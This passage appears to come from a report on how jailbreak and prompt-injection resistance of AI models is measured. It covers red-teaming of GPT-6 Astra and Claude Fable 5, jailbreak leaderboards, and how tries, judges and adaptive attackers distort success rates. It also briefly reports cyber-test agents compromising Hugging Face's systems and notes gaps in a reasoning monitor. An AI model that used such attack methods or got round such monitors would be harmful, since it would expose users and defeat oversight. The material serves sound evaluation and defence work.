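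In December 2025, AISI reported that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The figures come from two systems, which AISI describes only as leading systems, rather than from one system retested after a fix. The UK government called the rise an improvement "between model generations", which suggests more strongly than AISI's wording that both systems belong to a single line of models.

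AISI also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. In data from a public competition, scores on a science test explained about 10% of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the strength of guardrails mostly to the effort companies put into them. A provider therefore can't assume that a newer, more capable model will be harder to break than the one it replaces.

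### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

For Astra, OpenAI first reran jailbreaks from earlier testing against the model with its guardrails switched on. It judged the cyber jailbreaks by whether the model could still complete ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. None of the old jailbreaks produced a qualifying attack, and neither did systematic variations of them.

OpenAI then searched for new techniques and found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. It added mitigations and says it is still testing them against new and adapted attacks. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks it found or how often they work against the patched system, so readers can't tell whether the mitigations worked.

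One measured part of this search used about 200,000 hours of computing on the equivalent of an Nvidia A100 chip, or roughly 23 years on a single chip. This figure covers only the model under attack, not the attackers. The attackers could also read Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which should have made jailbreaks easier to find. This makes it hard to estimate from the 200,000 hours what an outsider would need.

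Four private red-teaming firms also attacked Astra and could see which stage of the guardrails had blocked each request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which were that it unlock behaviour the policies forbid and leave the model able to do the work. This is a sensible standard for serious attacks, but the firms may have found lesser bypasses that didn't count. OpenAI doesn't report how long the firms worked, so the result is hard to compare with the thousands of hours in Anthropic's bounties.

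SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, measured the effects of the stronger guardrails. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about half. But false refusals rose from 10 to 47 per thousand harmless requests. In OpenAI's own biology test, they rose less, from 11 to 22 per thousand.

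OpenAI reports that, across all topics, Astra handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. The overall refusal rate for harmless requests can fall even if biologists are refused more often, as long as most other users aren't. A provider that checked only the overall rate would miss the increase for biologists.

Gray Swan, a company that makes automated red-teaming tools, tested Astra with 1,810 prompt injection attacks. It estimates that an attacker with 15 tries would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether 8.5% is low enough for release depends on what the agent can do after an attack succeeds.

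### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The attack success rate is only one part of it. To justify releasing an agent with Gray Swan's 8.5% rate, a provider might argue that real attackers are no better than the testers, that the agent asks before spending money, and that monitoring would stop an attack before it reached many users. The provider would also have to estimate how much harm could still occur, as in Clymer and colleagues' example, and explain why that much is acceptable, as called for in the EU's Code of Practice. A critic could then accept the 8.5% but dispute, say, the claim about monitoring.

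OpenAI wrote an internal Safeguards Report on Astra. Its Safety Advisory Group used the report to make a recommendation before the company's leadership decided. The published summary names the disasters OpenAI considered, including attacks on critical infrastructure and the financial system. It concludes that the guardrails are sufficient but gives no estimate of the remaining risk. As a result, outsiders can examine much of the evidence but not how OpenAI weighed it. OpenAI has a good reason to withhold details that would help attackers, but an overall risk estimate would be less useful to them.

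A good safety case should also list in advance the findings that would overturn it. A single universal jailbreak defeats an argument that depends on nobody finding one. An argument that depends only on jailbreaks taking a lot of effort and the provider noticing them quickly might survive a single jailbreak, but a month of undetected abuse would defeat it.

### Releasing Astra with limited cyber features

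OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Agents running a cyber test had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it improved how it isolated and monitored its training systems. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached "Critical", the level in its safety framework for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. It also judged that the guardrails "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

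OpenAI released the model two days later but withheld its most advanced cyber features from ordinary users. A small group of testers would get them first, then approved security workers through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a small exploit to prove that a flaw is real, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%.

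For most users, this restriction removes a risk that retraining and filters only reduce. It also makes a jailbreak result for one version weak evidence about the other. With Daybreak Blue, safety depends much more on whether OpenAI approves the right people and whether somebody steals their accounts, so users must turn on extra account security. OpenAI expected the guardrails to interrupt more legitimate work than it ultimately wants, including some tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

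### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, private firms and the US and UK governments had red-teamed the model for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

The withdrawal followed a government order, not a failed release test. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the US Department of Commerce. The order imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer guardrails. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

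Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a jailbreak found by Amazon researchers. It got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, and all of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new.

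The comparison with weaker models matters especially because Fable 5's filters pass cyber requests to one of them, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that, as a result, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. A bypass is most dangerous if it gives users abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, but Opus 4.8 could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

Anthropic trained a new filter against the technique, and CAISI tested the guardrails before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new filter flags harmless coding requests more often, but Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, so outsiders can't judge how much the fix affected users.

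The episode also shows why jailbreak counts can be a misleading measure of safety. Anthropic says the reported bypass reached only requests in Fable 5's wide "safety margin", which are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution. A provider that blocks more of these requests gives testers more blocks to bypass, so it may receive more reports of successful jailbreaks than a more permissive provider, even if its own product is safer.

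Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreak severity. It proposes rating a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily other people could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease of use, since it apparently needed no elaborate prompt. The decision to withdraw a model could depend on how much weight each criterion gets. Anthropic has since published a draft of the scale and asked for criticism.

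Anthropic argues that if recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general rule, almost all new releases would stop. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, which lends that argument some support. But the government had to act before anyone had agreed on what counts as a serious jailbreak, and when the model had been in public use for only three days.

Anthropic could at least withdraw Fable 5 within hours. A company that releases a model's weights can't recall the copies, and AISI points out that it can't patch jailbreaks in them either. It therefore needs stronger evidence before release than a company that can withdraw its model.

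### Monitoring and bounties after release

For Astra, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools. If the monitor detects a serious unauthorised action, it can pause or end the conversation. The monitor runs alongside the model, so the model may finish a harmful action before the monitor stops it. The monitor's coverage also varies between products. A separate system looks for misuse by people, and OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that trigger it repeatedly.

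Investigating an attack usually requires records of it. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, a policy it admits has lost it goodwill. OpenAI still honours its agreements not to retain some customers' data, so it can't always explain in detail why its monitor stopped a conversation. Either choice is defensible, but a provider that keeps less data will find it harder to turn an attack into a regression test.

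Bounties can reveal attacks that monitors miss. OpenAI has a Safety Bug Bounty, and researchers can report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through a programme on HackerOne. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and it has promised to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. OpenAI also has a round-the-clock response programme.

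A fast repair helps only after somebody has noticed the problem. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent within one business day of CAISI's report, but that figure excludes the time the vulnerabilities existed before the report. If criminals use an attack for three weeks before anyone reports it, cutting the repair time from two days to one reduces the exposure from 23 days to 22.

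## How far apart reported gains are, and what each one counts

Published gains from safer models and new guardrails range from almost nothing to more than a hundredfold. The table lists eleven of them in order of size. The fold change compares failure rates before and after the fix, except for AISI's figure, which compares the time attackers needed. A dash means the source gave only a relative figure.

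| Who measured what | Before | After | Fold change | Attacker | Attempts | Judge | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: Gemini with a tool it had not trained on | 100% | 94.6% | 1.06 | Program that searched afresh for each model | 4,320 queries before, 2,160 after | Whether Gemini sent private data | No direct measure |
| SecureBio: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 33.8% | 17.1% | 2 | Requests the model should refuse | Fixed set | Whether the model refused | From 10 to 47 per 1,000 |
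| Anthropic: separate filters and exchange filter | 0.0187 vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0088 | 2.1 | Paid human testers | 695,000 queries before, 226,000 after | Detail in answers to eight questions | Share of traffic refused fell from 0.073% to 0.038% |
| Meta: MART, human judges | 17.2% | 8.0% | 2.2 | Held-out written prompts | Fixed set | People | Helpfulness fell 3% to 4% |
| Meta: MART, automated judge | 31.4% | 4.8% | 6.5 | Held-out written prompts | Fixed set | Model that also chose the training data | Helpfulness fell 3% to 4% |
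| OpenAI: replies about psychosis and mania | 73% | 8% | 9 | Difficult test conversations | Fixed set | Automated | No figure |
| Anthropic: 2025 filters | 86% | 4.4% | 20 | Generated prompts | Fixed set | Automated | Up 0.38 points |
| AISI: two leading systems, six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | 40 | AISI's own experts | Until they succeeded | Whether the jailbreak was universal | No figure |
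| OpenAI: severe biology attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 89.7% | 1.8% | 50 | Jailbreaks built to beat older models | Fixed set | Whether the model refused | From 11 to 22 per 1,000 in another test |
| Vendor's claim, Anthropic: new filter for Fable 5 | — | "Over 99%" blocked | Up to 100 or more | One reported technique | Not stated | Not stated | Higher, no figure |
| Peng and colleagues: retrained filter, similar attacks | — | 99.6% lower | 240 | Six known strategies | Fixed set | Automated | Barely rose |

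The two Meta rows report the same comparison of the same models, scored by different judges. Human judges found a 2.2-fold improvement and the automated judge found a 6.5-fold one, so the threefold difference between the rows comes from the choice of judge rather than the models' behavior.

The rows also count different things. OpenAI's 50-fold gain is a drop in the share of known attacks that got an answer, while AISI's 40-fold gain is an increase in the time an expert needed to find a jailbreak. Suppose a new filter blocks 98% of known jailbreaks that used to work, but an expert still finds one that works in ten minutes, as before. The first measure would show a 50-fold gain and the second would show none.

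The figure for Fable 5 is Anthropic's claim about its own product, and it covers only the technique that Anthropic built the filter to stop. It is reasonable evidence that the filter works, but not that Fable 5 became 100 times safer.

### The same attacks on four companies' models

Finding out how much of this spread is real requires testing different systems in the same way. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, which the research group FAR.AI ran in July 2026. The group combined 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, into complete attacks, which it calls variants. Software picked 1,000 variants at random from more than 100 million possible ones, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

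The test had 360 goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were requests for technical information with little legitimate use, and half were requests with an openly stated harmful aim. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the goals in a domain.

Running every variant on every goal would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues first tried each variant on eight goals per domain. Variants that worked on at least half of these went on to 24 new goals, and those that worked on at least half of the new goals went on to the full 72. A jailbreak that succeeds 75% of the time would fail the first screen by chance only about 3% of the time, so the screening should have eliminated few jailbreaks that effective.

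| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen variants | Estimated cost of finding one at random | Goals met without any jailbreak, in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 | 15 of 360 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 | 1 of 360 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in any one domain | 0 of 360 |
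| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in any one domain | 1 of 360 |

All four models refused nearly everything when the testers asked plainly, so the differences appeared only under attack. By the rule of three, up to about 0.3% of the attack variants could work on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 6.3% on Grok 4.5. That is at least a 20-fold difference, with the same attacks, goals and judge for every model. The variants share techniques, so they are not fully independent and the true limit is somewhat higher than 0.3%, but much of the difference between these companies is clearly real.

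The cost estimates assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit and who screens each variant on a few goals before testing it thoroughly. Such an attacker would spend $102 to find a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5, compared with $719 without the screening. The dollar amounts depend heavily on the attacker's method, but the ranking of the models stayed the same under every assumption Timm and colleagues tried. The $14,200 figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical minimum that depends on how much testing FAR.AI did, so those models could cost far more to break.

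The choice of attacker mattered almost as much as the choice of model. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random variants were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's, a 12-fold difference between two attackers with the same techniques. On Gemini, the difference was 26-fold. The expert succeeded mostly in domains where random search had already done well, so the extra jailbreaks came from exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently.

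Biology was the exception for the two weaker models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random search found no universal jailbreaks in that domain for either. Among the expert's variants, the older Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology and Grok 4.5 had none, so SpaceXAI could truthfully report that it had eliminated them all. But in each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, and it had more in total under random search. Reporting only the biology results would therefore suggest that Grok 4.5 was safer than its predecessor, the opposite of what the results for all five domains suggest.

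FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses because they cost too much to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can work where fixed ones fail, so a zero in their table shows only that a model meets a minimum standard of resistance. They tested only chat, without agents or tools, and didn't check whether the answers were correct or would have helped someone do harm.

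The study's more serious gap is that it included no harmless requests. Anthropic's system blocked every plain harmful request before Fable 5 produced any text. OpenAI's system did the same for most biology and cyber requests. In the other three domains it blocked at most a fifth, so GPT-5.6 Sol itself had to refuse the rest. Both approaches led to zero universal jailbreaks. They may affect chemists and security researchers very differently, but we can't tell from FAR.AI's data which company turns away more of them.

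FAR.AI uses the same attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires a developer to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found combination of these techniques reliably gets its model to give usable help with such weapons or with cyberattacks. A common pass mark for jailbreaks is useful because most evaluation frameworks let each provider set its own. Timm and colleagues caution that a model that passes may still be insecure, since the standard leaves out whole classes of attack. If a model fails, they say, its developer has not made good use of defences that competitors have already described publicly and deployed.

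They attribute the better results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced its filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added its own layers with ChatGPT Agent that July. This explanation is plausible, and the previous models from both companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in the test. But FAR.AI didn't run these variants on the companies' models from before 2025, so its leaderboard can't show how large the improvement was.

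A second common test, on weaker systems, found much smaller effects. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models whose weights anyone can download. It used 264 prompts in 11 categories of harm, both as written and after software had applied 11 known kinds of jailbreak. On average, the jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, or by about 7.6 percentage points. For the three smaller models, the increase was about 21 points.

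Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. They may have refused because they recognised the style of a jailbreak, or they may have failed to understand the altered request. If a developer trained a model to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak, its score would improve even if it became no better at recognising harm. The 11.08% and 18.65% describe the same models without and with an attack, respectively, though they are easy to mistake for results from before and after a failed fix.

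### One try or several hundred

The companies in the first table did not use a common test, so their numbers may not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must measure its quantity accurately. They liken a failure of the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. A larger trial would not fix this, because the survival periods would still differ.

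Their main example is a 2023 study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues of two ways to attack Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The study reported success on 89% of requests for its own method and 31% for an older one. The team collected 392 responses to each request with its own method and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, but took only one response with the older method. If every response had only a 1% chance of success, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of 392 succeeded (1 − 0.99³⁹²). The new method may still be better, but this comparison can't show it.

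Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own version of the experiment. When they took one response per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under almost all settings of the model. When they took 49 and counted only the best, the rate rose as the settings made the responses more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost never worked, and a small chance is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

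They also put 160 requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak, and 83% succeeded at least once in 50 tries. In an earlier study with about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference means little. But a red team that reports 88% for an elaborate attack should first check how often the plain requests succeed when repeated.

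The same arithmetic applies to guardrails. Suppose that each try against Anthropic's 2025 filters has an independent 4.4% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in ten tries is

1 − (1 − 0.044)¹⁰ ≈ 36%.

Without the filters, an attacker with an 86% chance of success on each try would almost always succeed at least once in ten tries. The filters therefore reduce the success rate 20-fold for an attacker who tries once, but less than threefold for one who tries ten times. This calculation leaves out the extra time the second attacker would need and the risk of losing the account.

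The 36% is an upper estimate for ten repeats of the same prompts. If 4.4% of the prompts worked every time and the rest never did, the rate after ten tries would still be 4.4%. Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the AI judge that counted successes on half of the unchanged requests after 100 tries had counted none after one try. If a provider publishes only the rate for one try, readers can't tell where its system falls in this range.

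Two results can even switch order when they are compared over the same number of attempts. Gray Swan's 8.5% for prompt injections against GPT-6 Astra is about twice Anthropic's 4.4%, but Gray Swan's figure allows for 15 tries. With 15 independent tries, Anthropic's 4.4% would become 49%. The tests involve different attacks and harms, so neither comparison shows which system is safer.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving every attack the same number of calls to the target model and reporting the success rate at each number of calls, up to 100. The paper uses calls because every outside attacker needs them, any tester can count them, and a provider can limit them or ban an account that makes too many suspicious ones. It reports the attacker's own computing separately. Some of the attacks that needed very few calls to the target model needed many to the attacker's own model.

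A retest of 11 published attacks used 200 harmful requests. On a small Llama model, one attack succeeded on 60.5% of the requests after five calls and another on 43.5%. After 100 calls, the first had reached 91.5% and the second 96.0%, so which attack looked stronger depended on the number of calls allowed.

The same data show that which model looks safer can depend on the attack, even when the budget is equal. With one attack and up to 100 calls, GPT-4o failed on 54.5% of requests and one of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models failed on 71.0%. With another attack and the same budget, GPT-4o failed on 85.0% and the gpt-oss model on 22.5%. Across all 11 attacks, the gpt-oss model's failure rate ranged from zero to 97%. Without breaking any rule, a provider that tested only one attack could have reported nearly any level of safety for this model.

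### Test questions that break no rule

A rate can also fail the second condition, accuracy, because of the requests in the test. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts that another team had written to violate the policies of large AI companies. Without any jailbreak, models had answered between 31% and 52% of them, and more than 80% in some categories. Many of the prompts were harmless, such as a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions, so the high rates don't necessarily mean the models were very unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten prompts on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

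Harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful distort the measured gain and can make a worse fix score better. Suppose a test has 70 harmful requests and 30 mislabelled ones. The old system answers 40 of the harmful requests and all 30 harmless ones, so its measured attack success rate is 70%. A good fix cuts the harmful answers from 40 to 4 and still answers the harmless requests. The measured rate falls to 34%, so a real reduction of 90% looks like one of 51%. A cruder fix that also blocks all the harmless requests would score 4%, an apparent reduction of 94%.

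In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to correct both the requests and the scoring. They reviewed about 18,000 responses from six popular test sets and found many requests that were vague, that no model would refuse, or that had an ordinary use. From 1,823 requests, they selected 200 and rewrote most of them. For each one, they listed the specific facts and steps an attacker would need, 4.3 on average. Six safety experts reviewed the lists, and an AI judge checked which of the listed items a response contained.

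Some of the retested jailbreaks had reported success rates above 90%, but the best scored about 30% on the new benchmark. This is good evidence that older tests exaggerated how much useful help attackers were getting, but it doesn't mean that the attacks are a third as effective as people thought. The new score is the average share of listed points that the responses covered. It would be 30% if every response covered 30% of the points, or if three responses in ten covered all of them and the rest covered none. Counting only complete answers would give 0% in the first case and 30% in the second, and counting everything other than a refusal could give 100% in the first. The comparison fails the first of Chouldechova's conditions because the old and new figures measure different quantities on different requests.

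The listed points do make judges more consistent. With them, the variance between three AI judges fell by at least 76%, roughly halving the typical distance between their scores. But judges can agree and still be wrong if the list omits something important or gives a trivial fact as much weight as a crucial step. *JailMeter* (2026), a paper on a rival scoring method, objects that fixed guidelines can be too restrictive for open-ended requests, where an attacker could succeed by a route nobody listed. The models in the GuidedBench test date from 2024 or earlier, so its scores don't measure how well current guardrails work.

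### What a judge's mistakes do to a gain

Even with good requests and equal attempts, the judge makes mistakes. As Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, points out, automated judges and not people assign nearly all published attack success rates. Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that, for one response per request, the expected result is

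measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

If a judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, and a fix lowers the true attack success rate from 50% to 5%, the measured rate falls from 50% (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) to 14% (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95). The tenfold reduction is measured as about 3.6-fold. With this judge, the measured rate would be 10% even if a guardrail stopped every attack.

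False positives cause most of this distortion. If the judge had missed 30% of successful attacks but had no false positives, the measured success rate would have been 35% before the fix and 3.5% after it. Both rates would be too low, but they would still show the tenfold improvement. A provider with strong guardrails should therefore worry most about a judge that marks failed attacks as successful, because at a low success rate nearly every attack it judges has failed. Maple and colleagues found that the AI judges they used often marked safe responses as unsafe.

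If a judge has the same error rates before and after a fix, the measured fall in percentage points equals the true fall multiplied by TPR − FPR. This factor can't be more than 1, so the judge can make an improvement look smaller in points, but not larger. In Meta's MART, however, the automated judge measured a fall of 26.6 points, while people measured a fall of 9.2. If the human ratings are roughly right, the judge's error rates must have been different for the final model's answers than for earlier ones, probably because the judge had also chosen the training data. The human ratings also contain some error, but it would have to be very large to explain a difference of 17 points.

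A judge can also make different kinds of mistakes on two systems even when neither has trained on its verdicts. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. Because its mistakes on the two systems differ, it reports a success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. An earlier study found a similar problem with a real model. Two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's typical kinds of safe response for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

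FAR.AI published its judge's error rates, so a reader can apply the formula to its leaderboard. On 600 human-labelled responses, the judge counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful attacks. If those errors occurred evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of goals to reach a measured 75%. FAR.AI's standard for a universal jailbreak is therefore much stricter than the 75% figure suggests, and its counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

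The problem is worst in biology, where the judge missed a third of successful attacks. A jailbreak that worked on every biology goal would score about 67% on average and usually fail to qualify. These misses could partly explain the two weaker models' clean results in biology. They can't fully explain them, because the same judge found ten universal biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini both blocked most plain biology requests before producing any text. The error rates also come from a specially balanced sample and may not hold for any particular jailbreak. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the other domains are harder to explain this way, because the same judge found dozens of universal jailbreaks there in the other two models.

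Judges sometimes disagree without any of them being wrong. The eight judges that Wan and colleagues compared all agreed that 918 of 1,040 responses from two Llama models were failed attacks and that 10 were successful. The 112 on which they disagreed included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had counted as successes, so whether most of these successes were counted depended on the judge. One judge found Llama 2 more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3, another found the reverse, and the annotator saw little difference.

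Wan and colleagues explain part of this by separating two questions that judges often combine, whether the model did what the request asked and whether the response could cause harm. When one of the models responded to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two judges flagged it for violence and two others dismissed it as parody. Which judgment is right depends on the purpose of the test, which researchers rarely state. Of the 76 papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harm.

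The cutoff for success also changes the result. One judge in the study scored responses from 1 to 5. Wan and colleagues found that 4.6% of attacks succeeded when they counted scores of 3 or more, but only 1.3% did when they counted just 5s. A provider that raised the cutoff from 3 to 5 between two tests could report a reduction of more than 70%, even if the responses were the same.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports the largest disagreement between judges. One kind of attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to a check for refusal phrases, but on 2.7% according to an AI judge that looked for specific, convincing help. On one model, 31 of 50 responses that the researchers inspected reworded the request without refusing or helping. The order of judges from lenient to strict also changes with the attack. A third judge, a trained classifier, scored the first attack at 62.7%,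 far above the AI judge's 2.7%, but scored another attack at zero when the AI judge scored it at 37.3%.

A published rate usually can't be corrected later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the records from earlier studies were not detailed enough to reanalyse. A reader would need the result of every try on every prompt to restate Anthropic's 4.4% for an attacker with ten tries. The reader would also need human labels for a sample of responses from both the guarded and the unguarded model to correct it for the judge's mistakes.

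## Why gains shrink against new attackers and new tests

A static test is a fixed set of attacks written without reference to the guardrail it tests. Suppose ten attacks each work half the time on an old system, and a fix stops nine of them completely. The average success rate falls from 50% to 5%, a tenfold improvement. But an attacker who notices that nine attacks have stopped working will use the tenth, which still works half the time, so the fix only slows this attacker down a little.

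A static test measures the average success rate of the attacks in it. An adaptive attacker, who observes the guardrail's responses and changes approach, does about as well as the best attack they can find, which may be one nobody had thought of when the provider chose the test. A fix can therefore greatly lower the average while leaving the best attack just as effective.

### Attacks written for the new model

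In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a government agency now called CAISI, measured this difference in an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released three months earlier. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the tests, which used AgentDojo, a public framework in which an agent carries out everyday tasks, such as handling email or bank payments, and comes across hidden instructions. The upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor.

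CAISI and the UK's AISI then developed attacks specifically for the upgraded model, using some of the tasks in one simulated workplace, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest previously known attack. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the target's environment.

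The model was the same in both tests, so the 11% greatly overstated its protection. The upgrade may still have helped, since the older model might have done even worse against attacks tailored to it, but CAISI gave no results for such attacks.

CAISI also repeated attacks that tried to make the agent carry out five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% after one try to 80% after 25 tries. It would have risen further if every attack had the same chance of success on each try, so the agent must have resisted some attacks very consistently. The tasks also differed greatly in danger, which the average doesn't show. For example, attacks that made the agent run a malicious script often worked, and running one could enable many other attacks.

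*The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, found the same problem across the field. The researchers tested twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers. Their adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

### Attackers who learn from each reply

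An attacker can also adapt during a single test. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, has 21 scenarios in which a model does a job such as reviewing expense claims or drafting replies to customers. An attacking model controls part of the material and tries to make the defending model break a rule. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles in 945 contests overall. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see all the earlier replies, while the defender started each round with no memory of the previous ones.

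Cisco, which sells AI security products, made a similar comparison. It tested 15 models from five companies with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could rephrase or escalate, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. The table gives attack success rates from both studies.

| Model | Jain and colleagues: first round | Jain and colleagues: within 15 rounds | Cisco: one message | Cisco: conversation |
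|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% | — | — |
| Gemini 3 Pro | — | — | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | — | — | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The first two columns come from the same recorded contests, so the increase can't be due to a different set of attacks or a different judge. Jain and colleagues give slightly higher 15-round rates in their conference abstract, ranging from 8.3% to 19.0%. In either version, a provider that scored only the first round would have reported almost perfect protection.

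More rounds give an attacker both more tries and more information. To separate the two, Jain and colleagues ran a further test on three scenarios and limited every contest to 15 tries. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those who couldn't won none. By the rule of three, the true success rate of attackers without that information could still be about 8%, but in this test learning from earlier attempts mattered more than repeated tries.

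The benchmark's designers revised the scenarios to let successful attacks emerge over several rounds, which partly explains the gap between the first round and the fifteenth. Other tasks might show a smaller gap. However, the success rate was still rising when the contests ended. The choice of attacker also had a large effect. The three defenders failed in 14% to 21% of contests when Opus attacked, compared with 3% to 7% when GPT-5.4 did.

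Cisco's results show that a single-message test can also rank models in the wrong order. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on single messages but clearly worse in conversations. Three of Amazon's models, including Nova Micro, were more vulnerable to single messages than to conversations, so a conversation test can't simply replace a single-message test.

### Public contests

Public contests bring in attackers who have no reason to use the provider's favourite methods. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analyse one that Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with government institutes and AI companies. It offered $40,000 in prizes and attracted 464 people, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and show no sign of it in its final reply to the user.

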